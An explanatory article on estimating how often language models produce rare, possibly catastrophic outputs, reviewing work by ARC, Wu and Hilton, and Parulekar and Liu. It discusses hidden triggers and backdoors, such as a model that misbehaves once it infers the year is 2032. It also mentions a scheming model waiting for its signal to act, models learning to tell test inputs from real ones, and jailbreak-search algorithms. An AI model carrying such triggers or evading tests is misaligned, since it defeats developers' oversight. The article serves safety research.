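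Some features in real language models are probably correlated. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activations into separate features. It reports that features often occur together when a text mixes concepts or when one concept is closely correlated with another. In experiments on artificial data, its training method clearly recovered the features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a threshold. The features for which the product rule fails worst may therefore also be the hardest to identify.

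A developer who reports 10⁻⁴⁰ is in effect claiming to be almost certain that the features have no common cause. If there is a 1% chance that the one-in-a-thousand condition exists, that possibility alone adds 0.01 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁶, to the developer's probability of seeing the behaviour on a random input. This probability is a degree of belief, not the model's failure rate. For the contribution to fall to 10⁻⁴⁰, the chance that such a condition exists would have to be below 10⁻³⁶, and nobody can be that sure of anything about a trained network.

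The product is also a bad training target. Suppose a developer trains the model to lower it, and training removes only the activations outside the hidden condition. Each feature's rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0009, and the product falls from 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 10⁻⁶¹, but the twenty features still activate together on about one input in 8,000.

### The president, the news and the date

The 2032 model could easily work this way. Hilton imagines that it has three neurons, one that checks the president's name and two that check other details, and that it behaves badly if all three fire.

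Suppose the other two neurons check the news stories and the printed dates. Suppose, as before, that in 2026 one input in ten million passes for a text from the 2030s, that each check fires on 95% of those, and that each also fires by accident on one in a thousand other inputs, perhaps because the text is satire or science fiction. The product rule gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹ that all three checks fire. The true probability is about 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, because a text that passes for one from the 2030s sets off all three checks 86% of the time. The checks are largely redundant as safeguards because the year causes all of them to fire.

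By 2033, when 99% of inputs meet the condition, the product rule gives 0.83 and the true probability is 0.85, so the product is about 2% too low. In 2026, when the trigger is rare, the product is 87 times too low for the same model and the same three checks. The rule is accurate only once the trigger is common, when a developer could count the failures instead.

A tester can also make the checks independent by randomising the details of a fake article, as Hilton proposed. If the tester draws each detail separately and each neuron responds only to its own detail, no common cause links the checks, and the product of their probabilities is correct for that distribution. The product would still be wrong for real articles, because their details all depend on the year in which they were written.

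### A network that computes the same thing twice

The common cause can also be in how the network computes its answer. The Alignment Research Center describes a function h that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, and is so complicated that nobody can predict its value without running it. The first layer of a network computes h(x) and passes the result on together with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the network outputs 1 on every input. An estimator that works through the network one layer at a time cannot detect that both values come from the same calculation, so it treats them as independent and estimates the probability of a match at 0.5.

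A factor-of-two error is tolerable, but such errors multiply. If a network compared twenty such pairs and misbehaved only when all of them matched, it would misbehave every time, yet multiplying the probabilities would give an estimate of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

Parts of a network that merely share an input cause a milder version of the problem. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit that checks whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1, checks whether x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks pass. With three fair coin flips as inputs, this happens 1/8 of the time. An estimator that treats the two checks as independent gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, because it counts the requirement on x₂ twice.

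Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Christiano and colleagues work through a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two gates is on. If the gates were independent, each with probability 3/8 of being on, the circuit would output 1 with probability 30/64, or 47%. But the gates share an input and tend to be on or off together, so the true probability is 25%. Checks that exclude each other are the extreme case. If one feature is active only on texts written entirely in French and another only on texts written entirely in German, and each is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying gives a one in 10,000 chance that both are active, when the true chance is zero. Overestimating is usually safer than underestimating, although a developer could waste a lot of effort on a trigger that no input can set off.

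### Correlations that exist only in the world

In the examples so far, someone who studied the network closely enough might have found the link, at least if the 2032 model really computes a year. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example where close study may not help. Suppose inspection reveals that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that two of 10,000 sampled prompts have each property. Multiplying the three frequencies gives (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write cruel prompts may also tend to write false and pointless ones. If the three properties always came together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, 25 million times higher. A negative correlation would make the probability lower than the product.

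The sample can't settle whether the properties are linked. An overlap between the two untrue prompts and the two unkind ones would be strong evidence of a link, because it would have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of occurring if the properties were independent. But the absence of any overlap is weak evidence against a link. If one prompt in 100,000 had all three properties, a sample of 10,000 would still contain no such prompt 90% of the time, and the product of the three probabilities would be too low by a factor of more than a million.

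Matolcsi argues that this correlation is a fact about the people who write prompts and may leave no trace in the model's weights. He reports that the Alignment Research Center accepts this and thinks nobody can hope to do better. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the weights encode the correlation, and a good enough analysis should find it. The Center holds that the developer doesn't need to know anything about the correlation that the model hasn't learned.

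Matolcsi calls this a reasonable position but thinks it gives up the everyday use of the method. Developers want to know how often a deployed model will show some strange behaviour, and he expects that in most cases the model contains no estimate of that. He also says that after a year at the Center he still couldn't explain what it means to know as much as the model, or as much as the training process, about such a probability. The clearest case of a model with such knowledge is a scheming model that has its own estimate of how likely its signal to act is. Developers would want to extract that estimate, but the model would be using it while planning on one particular input, and Matolcsi doesn't see how tracking probabilities across a distribution of inputs would help find it.

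The Center's reply works better for the 2032 model than for the unkind prompt. A model that infers the year must compute something like the year, so the network contains a common cause that an estimator could find. There may be no such common cause for the unkind prompt, and Matolcsi seems to be right about that case.

A developer can solve part of the problem by including a model of the world in the calculation. The Alignment Research Center notes that a generative model can turn random noise into realistic inputs, and that one can treat the generator and the model under test as a single network. The weights of the combined network then include the correlations the generator has learned. The estimate can still be no better than the generator, which may be least accurate on the rare combinations that matter.

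### Conditioning on the common cause

Once a developer has found a common cause, correcting for it is simple. They estimate how often the cause is present, measure each feature's rate with and without it, multiply the rates within each case, and average the two products, weighted by how common each case is. This calculation gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the twenty features. For the network that computes h(x) twice, the cases are h(x) = 0 and h(x) = 1. The copies always match in both cases, so the average is 1.

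When two events have an obvious correlation and nobody suspects a further one, the general rule is to treat them as independent given whatever causes the correlation. Christiano and colleagues credit this rule to the mathematician Terence Tao.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the repair with a problem from logic called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a set of clauses that each join three conditions with "or", such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false or x₄ is true". The formula is true only if every clause is true. The task is to estimate the probability that the formula is true when each variable is set to true or false at random. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can even approximate this probability for every large formula, so 3-SAT is a fair stand-in for a model with a complicated trigger.

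The Center's first method assumes that the clauses are independent. A clause about three different variables fails in one of eight cases, so it holds with probability 7/8, and a formula with C clauses holds with probability (7/8)^C. The independence assumption is wrong if most of the conditions require variables to be true. The number of true variables is then a common cause of the clauses holding, because setting many variables to true makes most of the clauses hold at once.

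The second method conditions on m, the number of the n variables that are true. Given m, the clause quoted above holds with probability about 1 − (m/n)(1 − m/n)². For each value of m, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the clauses, then averages the products over m.

If a formula has 30 variables and 100 clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three randomly chosen variables to be true, multiplying the clauses' probabilities gives (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Conditioning on the number of true variables gives about 0.0069, which is more than 4,000 times as large and is the exact average over all formulas built this way. Nearly two thirds of that probability comes from settings with 20 to 22 true variables. Fewer than 5% of random settings have that many, but they satisfy the formula far more often, on average, than the rest.

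The repair fails if the developer conditions on the wrong thing. The Center's own example has three clauses over five variables:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

The formula holds for 20 of the 32 settings of its variables, or 62.5%. Assuming independence gives (7/8)³, or 67.0%, which is too high because no two of these clauses can fail together. For instance, the first clause can fail only if x₃ is true, and the second only if x₃ is false. Conditioning on the number of true variables still gives 67.0%, because that number has little to do with which clauses can fail together. Conditioning on x₂, x₃ and x₄ gives exactly 62.5%, since at most one clause can still fail in each of the eight cases. But the number of cases doubles with each variable conditioned on, so twenty variables would produce more than a million cases.

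Sometimes a single variable accounts for much of the error. If it appears unnegated in 20 clauses, setting it to true satisfies all 20. Splitting on that variable alone raises the first method's estimate about sevenfold. To correct for many such variables together, the Center suggests linear regression and cites *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) for the details. The regression has a smaller average squared error than the second method, but it can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

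The first method is exactly right on average for formulas chosen at random, but the Center warns that it can be badly wrong for a formula selected because it is easy to satisfy. Trained models are much more like the selected formula. If training produced twenty features because together they recognise one condition, that condition is their common cause, and the product rule is least accurate for the model the developer is worried about.

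Finding one common cause doesn't guarantee a better estimate either. Christiano and colleagues point out that a valid argument can move an estimate away from the truth if undiscovered factors have the opposite effect. For example, a developer might raise the estimate after finding a cause that links ten of the features, even though two of the other features can never occur together and the true probability is therefore zero.

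### Multiplying conditional rates

The product is always exact if, for every feature after the first, the developer replaces the overall rate with the rate among inputs where all the earlier features are active. With a hidden condition of probability 0.001, the rates are 1%, 8.9%, 82% and then about 90% for each of the other seventeen features, because the hidden condition almost certainly holds once three features are active. The product of these rates is the correct 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

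*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested a method of this kind on AI agents. The method, which Phuong and colleagues had proposed earlier, splits a task into milestones, measures how often an agent reaches each one after completing those before it, and multiplies the rates. The tests covered ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 100 attempts at each milestone and 100 at each whole task.

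The method was accurate when the team counted an attempt as a success only if the agent had passed every milestone in order. The measured success rate then fell inside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. When the team counted any correct final answer as a success, the rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten. On a task about quantities of freon gas, the method estimated a 56% success rate from the milestones, but the agent succeeded 91% of the time.

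The product underestimates success because agents can solve a task by routes that skip the milestones or take them in another order. A shared cause should add little error, since the method already multiplies conditional rates. The study therefore doesn't measure the bias in the twenty-feature example. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs is a better measured case of that bias.

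If a second set of internal features can also produce the target behaviour, even an exact probability for the first set is lower than the probability of the behaviour.

The one task that failed under strict grading comes closer to a hidden common cause. The agent had to modify a small program, run it, and modify it again. The milestone-based estimate of the success rate was 0.1%, but the measured rate was 1%. Only seven of the hundred attempts at the first milestone passed, all with poor solutions, and every attempt at the next milestone started from one of those seven. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%. The quality of the first solution evidently affected the agent's chance of passing the next milestone, so conditioning only on whether it had passed the first was not enough. Some of the error may also have been due to chance, since there were only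 seven solutions to start from.

Conditional rates are hard to measure when the common cause is very rare. If the hidden condition has probability 10⁻⁶, the second feature is active on 1.01% of the inputs where the first is active, barely above the 1% that independence predicts. The third is active on 1.7% of the inputs where the first two are, and the fourth on 39% of those where the first three are. But any given three features are active together on fewer than two inputs in a million, so a developer with 10,000 random samples would almost never see the inputs needed to measure the 39% rate that reveals the condition.

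Højmark's team could start each stage from a saved run that had passed the previous one. They compare this to subset simulation, a method from reliability engineering that samples the later stages directly from cases that have passed the earlier ones. It repeatedly makes random changes to such a case and keeps only the changes that still pass. For the twenty features, the developer would start from inputs that already activate the first few and look for nearby inputs that activate the rest.

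## Estimating how often random inputs produce a rare output

An estimate of a one-in-a-billion probability is hard to check because doing so takes billions of runs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used language models small enough to run billions of times. They then gave several estimation methods far less compute and compared the estimates with the true probabilities.

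A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a score for how well that token would continue the text. In this experiment the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, and the target behaviour is that one chosen token t comes out on top:

P(M_t(x) > M_i(x) for every other token i), for x drawn from D,

where M_t(x) is the logit of t on input x.

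The models were transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. One produces random hexadecimal digits, another produces English words in random order, and a third produces prompts such as "A for American R for Return", with random words after the letters. In all eight, each token is independent of the others.

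To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. For each model and distribution, they randomly picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two of the hexadecimal cases had fewer than 256 such tokens, so there were nearly 6,000 targets in all. Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many random inputs, naive sampling has a 48% chance of seeing a token of probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, and a 0.7% chance for a token of probability 10⁻⁷.

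### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one, then

P(event) = E_q[(p(x) / q(x)) × 1(x produces the event)].

E_q means the average over inputs drawn from q, and 1(...) is 1 if x produces the event and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the input's weight. An input that is a million times more likely under q than under p gets a weight of one millionth. The formula is exact as long as q gives nonzero probability to every input that can produce the event.

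Suppose an event has probability 10⁻⁸ under the original distribution and 1% under q. If we repeatedly drew samples of 65,536 inputs from the original distribution, about one sample in 1,500 would contain the event. A sample of the same size from q contains about 655 cases. If their average weight is 10⁻⁶, the estimate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, which matches the true probability. When the weights are all similar, 655 cases are enough to get within about 4% of the true value. When a few cases have much larger weights than the rest, the estimate depends mostly on how many of those cases the sample happens to contain.

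The difficulty is choosing q. Wu and Hilton's first version, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token at each position separately. It scores a token by the gradient of the target logit, which approximates how much the logit would change if that token were put in that position. The new probability of the token is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(score / T),

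where T, the temperature, controls how strongly the scores count. With T = 1, a token that had a 1% probability and scores three points higher than all the others rises to about 17%.

The scores are averages over inputs drawn from q, but q depends on the scores. ITGIS therefore starts with every score at zero, so q is initially the original distribution. It draws 256 inputs, averages their gradients, updates the scores, and draws the next 256 from the new q. After 256 batches, it averages the importance sampling estimates from all of them.

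ITGIS can fail when tokens matter only in combination. If the target logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no token in either position looks helpful on its own, so the scores give little guidance on which tokens to sample.

The second version, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores whole inputs, so it can account for combinations. Its q(x) is proportional to p(x) × exp(M_t(x) / T). This distribution can't be sampled directly, because turning the proportions into probabilities would require a sum over every possible input. MHIS instead takes a random walk through the inputs using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard technique for sampling from such distributions.

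At each step, the walk picks a random position in the current input and proposes a new token, favouring tokens that should raise the target logit, according to the gradient. It then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new input's probability under q to the old one's, corrected for how likely the walk was to propose the change in each direction. The unknown sum cancels out of this ratio. In the long run, the walk visits each input with a frequency equal to its probability under q.

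MHIS runs 32 walks in parallel and discards the first third of each, since the early steps still reflect the starting point. It does need the unknown sum to weight the remaining 65,536 inputs, but it can estimate that sum from the same inputs. MHIS makes one and a half times as many model calls as the nominal budget, including the discarded steps. Both versions also need gradients, which take extra compute.

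Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). They point out that any method of searching for bad inputs can become an importance sampling method if one can compute the importance weights.

### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, but Wu and Hilton's other two methods, which they call activation extrapolation, do not. These methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a probability distribution to its logits or activations, and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output t.

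The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records the gap between the target logit and the highest logit on each input. The token t has the highest logit when the gap is zero. If the gap averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian distribution gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula with a few adjustable constants, but the idea is the same.

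The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 300,000 times the normal distribution's. A sample of ordinary inputs is good evidence about the middle of a distribution but provides little about a point six standard deviations out.

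Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the presumption of independence to get more information from its sample. For each input in its sample, it records the model's last activations, a vector of 512 numbers from which the model computes all its logits. It then whitens these vectors, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. In the whitened space, it looks for the shortest vector for which t has the highest logit, and splits every activation into a part a along that vector's direction and a remainder b.

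The two parts are uncorrelated across the sample, and QLD treats them as independent. It can then combine any input's part a with any input's part b, so n real activations give n² synthetic ones. From 65,536 inputs it gets about 4.3 billion combinations, and its estimate is the fraction of them that make t the top output. QLD can count these without checking every combination, because for each b, the values of a that make t the top output form a single interval. After sorting the a values, it can quickly look up how many fall inside that interval.

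For example, suppose t wins only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is large on one input in 10,000. If a and b are independent, the true probability is 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about 6.6 with a large a and 6.6 with a large b, but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion synthetic combinations, and t wins in about 43 of them, so the estimate is 10⁻⁸. But if a hidden condition makes a and b large together on one input in 100,000, the sample will probably look much the same, and QLD's estimate will be about a thousand times too low.

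QLD also improves on naive sampling only if both parts contribute. Wu and Hilton calculate how many samples it takes to detect an event when a and b are Gaussian. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, QLD needs about 32,000 samples if the two parts contribute equally and 100,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other. If only one part contributes, it needs a billion, the same as naive sampling.

Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, describes activation extrapolation as a hybrid that uses the structure of the model's last step but relies on samples for everything before it.

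### Scoring the estimates

Squared error is useless for probabilities this small. If the truth is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. At a factor of a thousand, the losses are 5.9 for an overestimate and 992 for an underestimate. Large underestimates are therefore penalized far more than large overestimates, which seems reasonable when the event is a catastrophe. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so an uncertain forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they expect.

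An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate y with ay^c + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss. The constant b makes zero estimates slightly positive, while a and c correct any consistent tendency to estimate too high or too low. They fitted the correction for each token on the other tokens, to avoid understating a method's loss.

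The correction still uses the true probabilities of the other tokens, which a developer trying to estimate them for a real model wouldn't have. The corrected loss therefore measures how well a method's estimates indicate which tokens are rarer, and roughly by how much, but not how far off the raw estimates are. A method whose estimates were always 50 times too high would get a perfect score after correction.

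### Search beat extrapolation

Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average at every model size. The table gives the Itakura–Saito loss averaged over the eight input distributions. The first row is the loss from guessing the best single number for every token, which stands in for naive sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
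| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm of the probability, which is easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, a typical MHIS estimate was off by a factor of about 5, compared with 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant guess. So even the best method gave only rough estimates, and those included a correction fitted to the true probabilities.

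ITGIS's gradient scores worked best on the smallest model and got worse as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less like a sum of separate contributions from each token. The pattern is clearest on prompts of the form "A for American", where the loss of ITGIS rose from 0.80 with one layer to 2.30 with four, barely better than a constant guess, while the loss of MHIS fell from 1.23 to 0.55. If the trend continues, a search that scores tokens one at a time will be of little use on a modern model, which can have over a hundred layers.

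No method was best in every test. QLD beat MHIS at all three model sizes on random Spanish words. On hexadecimal digits with the four-layer model, every method did badly, and MHIS had the lowest loss, at 2.08.

QLD's error came mostly from treating the two parts as independent when they aren't. When Wu and Hilton used far more samples, QLD's performance improved and then levelled off, still worse than importance sampling. More samples would have fixed an uneven split between the two parts, so the remaining error must come from the independence assumption.

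The comparison may understate what search can do. The Alignment Research Center says that more advanced sampling methods, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten both of its own. Its researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in extrapolation, which can in principle work where search can't. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular code, but estimating that code's probability is easy, since treating the output as random gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

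### Splitting one rare event into many likely ones

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and targets with a new method and a new loss. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), is related to subset simulation and also multiplies a series of conditional rates.

The method works on activations and doesn't search for inputs. It scores each activation by subtracting the highest other logit from the logit of the target output t, so t becomes the top output when the score reaches zero. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and sets a threshold that about 40% of them exceed. It discards the rest, copies the remaining activations until there are 2,000 again, and randomly perturbs each copy while keeping its score above the threshold. It then repeats the process with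 higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero. At 40% per level, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The random moves need a rule for which activations are plausible, or they would reach activations that no input produces. GA-AMLS models each whitened coordinate with a Student's t-distribution and treats the coordinates as independent, an assumption that the levels themselves do not require. It therefore estimates the event's probability under this assumed distribution, which may differ from the probability under real inputs. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

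Parulekar and Liu measured how much the assumed shape matters, using 12 target tokens from each of three distributions. On hexadecimal digits, assuming a Gaussian shape gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 11 of the 12 tokens. With five degrees of freedom, which they used in their main experiments, this happened for one token, and with three it happened for none. The shape made little difference on the other two distributions, random English words and fragments of Python code. A developer who didn't know the true probabilities wouldn't know whether the shape mattered for their distribution.

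Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal the error either. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times each on 264 targets. Runs for the same token agreed closely, but the error varied widely between tokens. Five runs can agree to within 20% and all be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance of the error in any setting.

### The ranking depends on the cost of an underestimate

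Parulekar and Liu objected to Wu and Hilton's correction because it needs the true answers. Their alternative, Shifted-Power Bregman loss, scores the raw estimates and stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt,

multiplied by p^(α−2) so that a given relative error counts about the same however rare the event is. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α sets the relative cost of guessing too low and too high. At α = 1.5 the two cost the same, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the penalties when ε is negligible.

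| Error | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The methods ranked in a completely different order under this loss. The next table gives the averages over the eight input distributions for models with one, two and four layers.

| Method | Equal costs (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
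|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates more (α = 2), QLD did best at every size. QLD tends to guess too high, especially for the rarest tokens, and this scoring penalizes high guesses less. GA-AMLS has less bias overall, but its errors vary more from token to token, and its occasional very low guesses are penalized heavily.

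The importance sampling methods performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison but worst under both of Parulekar and Liu's settings. For the rarest tokens, they often found no input that produced the target, so they returned zero. Wu and Hilton had applied a correction that replaced those zeros with a reasonable number, chosen using the true probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu did not. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its estimates, but the lack of the correction probably explains more of the change in ranking.

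The new loss penalizes search somewhat harshly, because it treats an estimate of zero as a claim that the event is impossible. With equal costs, a zero has a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵, though both depend on the choice of ε. A sensible developer would read a zero as a failed search and report no estimate, whereas the other two methods would have given one.

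The averages also obscure large differences, since hexadecimal digits account for 98% of QLD's loss on the four-layer model at α = 2. The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to be the top output only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with equal compute after sorting the tokens by how often they had appeared. GA-AMLS had the lower loss for the rarer tokens at every model size, but QLD had the lower loss on the two larger models for tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

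GA-AMLS is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance sampling methods.

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the purpose, and that someone auditing for catastrophes may prefer one that errs high. This makes sense if the method reliably errs high. QLD did so on these models and inputs, but a common cause could make its estimate far too low, and such a cause is most likely in a model with a trigger.

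### What the methods could see of a trigger

The targets were ordinary tokens that the models rarely ranked first, not planted triggers. Many of these tokens may rank first when a lot of small influences point the same way. A trigger is more like a switch, which both kinds of method have trouble with.

Importance sampling can detect only the triggers that its search can reach. ITGIS and MHIS both search for inputs that increase the target logit, which works if an input that is nearly right already raises the logit a little. If the 2032 model reacts to each suspicious detail in an article, the search can add one detail at a time. If a model responds only to an exact nine-token phrase and eight correct tokens have no effect, the search has no increase in the logit to guide it toward the phrase.

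The estimate can also be far too low when the search finds one trigger but misses a more likely one. Suppose a model has two triggers that produce the same output. Trigger A has probability 10⁻⁸ under the original distribution, and the search has found it, so it makes up 1% of the inputs from q. Trigger B has probability 10⁻⁶ under the original distribution, but it looks nothing like A, so q gives it a probability of only 10⁻⁹. With 65,536 inputs from q, the developer sees about 655 cases of A and almost certainly none of B. The estimate is 10⁻⁸ with an apparent error of about 4%, but the true probability is about a hundred times higher.

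The formula still makes the estimate correct on average. In about one run out of 15,000, an input with trigger B turns up with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate jumps to 1.5%. In all the other runs, the estimate is a hundred times too low, and nothing in the data reveals the error. A developer could start several searches from different places, but searches that all follow the same gradient may miss the same triggers, like the five detectors.

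Extrapolation can work without sampling an input that sets off the trigger, but only if the trigger leaves some trace in the activations of ordinary inputs. Take the earlier example of a logit gap six standard deviations below zero, and add a switch that makes t win on one input in ten million. There is a 99.3% chance that none of the 65,536 sampled inputs sets off the switch. The fitted Gaussian then gives 10⁻⁹, which accurately estimates how often ordinary inputs make t win, but the true probability is a hundred times higher.

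Estimation is more likely to work if the parts of the trigger appear separately, as they would in Hilton's randomised articles. A method like QLD could record the effects of an unfamiliar president and an unlikely date, then estimate how often they would occur together, even if no article contains both.

### Why training against the estimate is adversarial training

A developer who can estimate the probability of a bad output might also want to lower it by training the model to reduce the estimate. With importance sampling, this is a familiar procedure.

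An importance sampling estimate is an average over sampled inputs, where each input that produces the bad output contributes its weight and the rest contribute zero. For a given set of inputs, a developer can lower the estimate only by changing what the model does on the inputs that produced the bad output. Finding such inputs and training on them is adversarial training, and the weights affect only how much each example counts. In practice, the developer would have to train on a smoother quantity, such as the logit of the bad output, because gradient descent can't use a yes-or-no result.

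The method therefore has the same weakness as adversarial training. In the example with two triggers, training could remove trigger A and lower the estimate from 10⁻⁸ to nearly zero, while the true probability would fall only from 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶. Wu adds that such training might only teach the model to tell artificial inputs from real ones.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation for this reason, even though it performed worse in their comparison. QLD's estimate depends on the activations of all the sampled inputs, including those on which the model behaved well. Training the model to lower this estimate would push those activations away from the region that produces the bad output, even if no one had found a bad input. No one knows yet whether this would work. The estimate could fall while the true probability stayed the same, as with the product of the twenty feature rates.

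Latent adversarial training, an existing method, has some of the same appeal. It searches for small changes to a model's activations that cause bad outputs, and trains the model to behave well despite them. The Alignment Research Center compares this to sampling from a distribution made of the observed activations plus Gaussian noise. On that view, the method also relies on an assumed distribution, although it doesn't produce a probability.

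### From one token to a full response

These experiments differ greatly from the behaviour that worries developers. Wu and Hilton point out that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token. A harmful plan or sabotaged code takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. A catastrophe detector that judges a whole response also provides nothing as convenient as a target logit, so a search has no obvious gradient to follow, and QLD can't predict which activations would trigger the detector.

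The inputs are unrealistic too. Tokens in real prompts aren't independent, but ITGIS only works if they are. GLD and QLD could use realistic inputs from a generative model without changes, while MHIS would need some adaptation. The models have at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their findings hold at modern scale. They cite safety in deployed systems as a motivation but don't claim to have shown anything about it.

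Researchers have begun to study full responses, usually by fixing the prompt and estimating how often random sampling from the model produces a rare result. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) both take this approach, and others apply importance sampling to the responses of large models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a form of splitting. They use the model's internal representations to judge which unfinished responses are more likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shift the sampling budget towards those responses. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than naive sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small models and modern large ones. Fixing the prompt makes the problem easier in one respect, because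 the estimator doesn't have to find the input that contains the trigger.

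## Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale from output probabilities

Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and harmful instructions another. A query's elicitation probability, p(x), is the chance that a sampled response to query x shows the target behaviour. The behaviour can be rare overall because every query has a low elicitation probability, or because very few queries have a high one.

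Suppose the target behaviour has an overall probability of one in a million. In a model with rare responses, every query might have a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing it, while in a model with rare queries, one query in a million might produce it every time and the others never. Either model would give about 1,000 bad responses to a billion random queries, and running each random query once can't distinguish them. But the difference matters to a user who wants the behaviour, because repeating any query will eventually work if the responses are rare, whereas the user must first find a bad query if the queries are rare.

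If n queries get one response each, the chance of at least one bad response is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

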